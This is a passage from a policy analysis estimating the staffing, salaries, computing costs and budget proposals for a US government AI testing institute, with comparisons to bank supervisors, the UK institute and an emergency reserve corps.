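IFP expects an institute to need fewer people to build tests over time. It argues that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the institute can move engineers to other work once they have built the first set. This seems optimistic, because models change within months and can recognise some tests. The institute would probably have to keep replacing its tests.

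Turnover does the most damage when high quit rates, slow training and long vacancies occur together. If 40 percent of staff quit each year, recruits need a year to become useful and posts stay empty for six months, the institute needs 323 posts to do the work of 129 people. In the formula, an institute gets no useful work done once q(t + h) reaches 1, because everybody leaves before becoming useful.

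### Salaries and computing

IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, based on the top salary on the ordinary federal scale, $195,200, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs. IFP allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. It adds 10 percent for overheads, then another 10 percent for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing.

With one support worker for every eight technical staff, these figures imply a yearly budget of about $18 million for checking claims, $52 million for independent testing and $82 million for standing teams. These budgets slightly overstate staff costs because they include salaries for vacant posts.

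But the UK institute spends the equivalent of about $89 million a year with just over 100 technical staff, so these budgets may be too low. Some of its money goes on policy staff and research grants, which partly explains the difference.

Computing is the item most likely to exceed its budget. For the institute with standing teams, computing's 8 percent share comes to about $5.6 million a year, or $58,000 for each of the 96 tests. The UK institute has warned that cheap tests can understate how good a model is at cyberattacks.

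Suppose that one attempt to break into a practice system costs $50 in computing, and that each cyber test covers 20 systems.

| Attempts on each system | Cost per model | Cost for 24 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20,000 | $480,000 |
| 200 | $200,000 | $4.8 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $24 million |

At 1,000 attempts, one of the four risk areas would use more than four times the whole computing budget. The $50 figure is only an assumption, but the range shows why an institute shouldn't set its computing budget as a fixed percentage of its payroll.

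Developers could let an institute use their models for free. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million of credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is spending on the lab, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is a good deal for a lab that uses AI to detect diseases, but it would be risky for an institute that tests the same companies, because a developer could limit the tests by limiting the credits.

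### Would higher pay save money?

Raising salaries might recover part of its cost if fewer people left. The institute with 161 posts has about 12 vacancies at any time, so it pays about 149 technical staff. A 10 percent raise would cost $19,500 per person a year, or $2.9 million a year in total.

Chen and colleagues found that 10 percent higher pay was associated with a yearly quit rate about 1.2 percentage points lower. If a 10 percent raise had the same effect at the institute, its quit rate would fall from 25 to 23.8 percent. The institute could then do the same work with about one fewer person, saving $0.4 million.

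The effect might be larger where more people already leave. At the financial regulators, the 1.2-point drop was about 15 percent of all departures. If the raise also cut departures at the institute by 15 percent, it would save about $1.3 million, less than half its cost. The raise would pay for itself only if it lowered the quit rate to about 16 or 17 percent.

Raises make more sense for specialists who are hard to replace. Suppose the institute needs the work of ten of them, each vacancy takes six months to fill, and recruits take 18 months to become useful.

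| | Quit rate | Posts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pay | 25% | 20 | $6.1 million |
| $100,000 more each, halving departures | 12.5% | 13 | $5.6 million |
| $100,000 more each, with the effect Chen and colleagues found | 19% | 16 | $6.5 million |

Even in the worse case, the raise adds only $0.4 million to the cost, and the institute has to replace about three specialists a year instead of five.

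The better argument for high pay is that it affects who applies. The formula leaves this out because it treats all trained staff as equally good. The America First Policy Institute says the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000, more than two and a half times the top of the ordinary federal scale.

Faster hiring would also reduce the effect of turnover. If the institute filled posts in five weeks instead of nearly four months, it would need 152 posts instead of 161. This would save little money, because empty posts cost little, but it would help if the law limited the number of specialists. The House bill limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew the proposal.

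### Faster releases and AI testers

In late November, the UK institute told the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The prime minister read the passage to members of Parliament (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If each developer released a major model every month, the institute with standing teams would need 227 posts.

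AI can also do some of the testing. IFP says running a test takes so much labour because evaluators have to try different tools and instructions to find out what a model can do at its best. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. AI models can do much of this reading, with people checking a sample.

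| | 4 releases a year | 8 releases a year | 12 releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the release testing | 161 | 194 | 227 |
| AI does half of it | 145 | 161 | 178 |
| AI does three-quarters of it | 137 | 145 | 153 |

If AI did half the release testing and releases became twice as frequent, the two changes would cancel out. Even if AI did all the testing, the number of posts would fall by only a fifth, unless AI also did some of the work on methods, incidents and standing teams, which it probably could. If it halved the work on methods and computing as well as on release testing, the institute would need 120 posts at the present rate of releases. Some of the savings on salaries would go on computing.

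A yearly average also understates the staff needed in busy periods. If three developers released models in the same month, the institute would have 144 staff-weeks of testing to do in about four weeks. That would take 36 people, ten more than the average. Bank supervisors face similar peaks. Correia and colleagues found that examinations more than double in frequency and length as a bank approaches failure.

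### How bank supervisors compare

Correia and colleagues cite an estimate that the OCC employs over 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300. Beyhaghi and colleagues put the national total at over 7,000 examiners and the number of bank holding companies examined each year at more than 2,500. The Federal Reserve alone spent $1.6 billion on supervision and regulation in 2017, about 19 times the budget of the institute with standing teams.

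Judged against these totals, 161 people could be far too many or far too few, depending on whether we scale by number of firms or by assets. There are about 2.8 examiners for every holding company, which would mean 17 for six AI developers. But the banks that the Federal Reserve supervised held about $19 trillion in assets, or roughly $2.7 billion for each of the 7,000 examiners. At that ratio, Anthropic alone would have more than 700 examiners if it were valued at $2 trillion, as it possibly could be.

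The two ratios differ mainly because banks vary so much in size. Counting examiners per firm treats a small-town bank like a global one, while counting them per dollar assumes that a bank 1,000 times as large needs 1,000 times the supervision. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that it needs only about 63 times as much. The right staffing level is therefore somewhere between the levels the two ratios imply. Small banks also bring down the average number of examiners per bank, whereas few frontier AI developers are small.

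The dollars also measure different things. A bank's assets are mostly loans and bonds that can lose value, while an AI company's valuation reflects the profits investors expect. Neither figure shows how much harm the firm could do to other people.

IFP also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on its institute as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model takes the same work whichever country does it.

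Teams at individual firms are a better comparison. The Federal Reserve had 15 full-time staff supervising SVB, a bank with about $211 billion in assets, and had wanted 20. If staffing needs grow with a bank's size as Eisenbach and colleagues estimate, a bank with $2.6 trillion in assets would need about 70 to 90. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that eight people per developer is modest by banking standards. With 70 people per developer, the institute would need over 600 posts.

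The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, with specialists elsewhere to help them. This suggests that a small resident team may be enough if it can call on a strong central staff, though a power plant changes much more slowly than an AI model.

### Published proposals

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader AI bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The other American proposals range from $20 million to $100 million.

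| Proposal for CAISI | Yearly budget | What it would roughly pay for |
|---|---|---|
| House committee bill | $20 million, 2027–32 | Checking claims |
| IFP, "limited" version | $26 million | Checking claims and a few independent tests |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | The same |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | Independent testing, perhaps with standing teams |
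| IFP, "equipped" version | $84 million | Standing teams |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | $100 million, 2027–29, plus fees | Standing teams and more computing |

The last column assumes that CAISI would spend the money on testing and supervising developers, but most of the proposals give it other work too. Under the draft bill, it would license private organisations that verify AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. It could charge fees to those organisations and to large developers. Even if the money is authorised, Congress still has to provide it each year.

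IFP's "equipped" version costs almost the same as the 161-post institute with standing teams. Its four main areas of work cost $52 million, enough for about 150 people at $350,000 each. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because IFP's list includes work on international standards and foreign AI, while the 161-post institute assigns many of its people to follow individual developers. Both budgets also use the same cost per person. IFP checked its estimate against the UK institute's staffing, so the estimate isn't independent evidence that an institute of that size is large enough.

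The draft bill would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the ordinary federal scale, while the America First Policy Institute suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on special terms, as the Pentagon already does with some specialists. Twenty is about an eighth of 161, which may be enough for the posts that are hardest to fill.

Under current law, agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the government's personnel office, but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. That limit is 28 percent more than the top ordinary salary but about half of what the median engineer in the industry earns. The personnel office can exempt certain critical posts from the limit.

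### A reserve for emergencies

LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on the government's payroll at competitive salaries would be too expensive. It instead proposes a national AI reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. Members would get security clearances in advance, train together regularly and leave their usual jobs for short periods in a crisis. LawAI also suggests paying contractors a retainer so that they can start at once.

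Reservists could cost much less than permanent staff. At $350,000 each, 200 permanent specialists would cost $70 million a year. Training 200 reservists for ten days a year at the same daily rate would cost about $3.2 million a year, plus the cost of clearances and any days they worked in an emergency.

The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar idea for a different purpose, with a $100 million pilot in the defence department. Members of its "Tech Force Reserve" would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Such a reserve could help an institute in a crisis or when several developers release models at once.

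Conflicts of interest would be the hardest problem. Many of the best experts work for AI developers and own shares or options in them. As LawAI points out, few would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work, and companies may refuse to lend people they need in the same crisis. A reservist from OpenAI could hardly investigate an OpenAI model, and OpenAI would have good reason not to show its secrets to a reservist from Anthropic.

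An institute could sort out much of this in advance by recording which developers each reservist may investigate and recruiting more people from universities and nonprofits. It would still need enough permanent staff to work out what the reservists should do, especially in the first days of an emergency.
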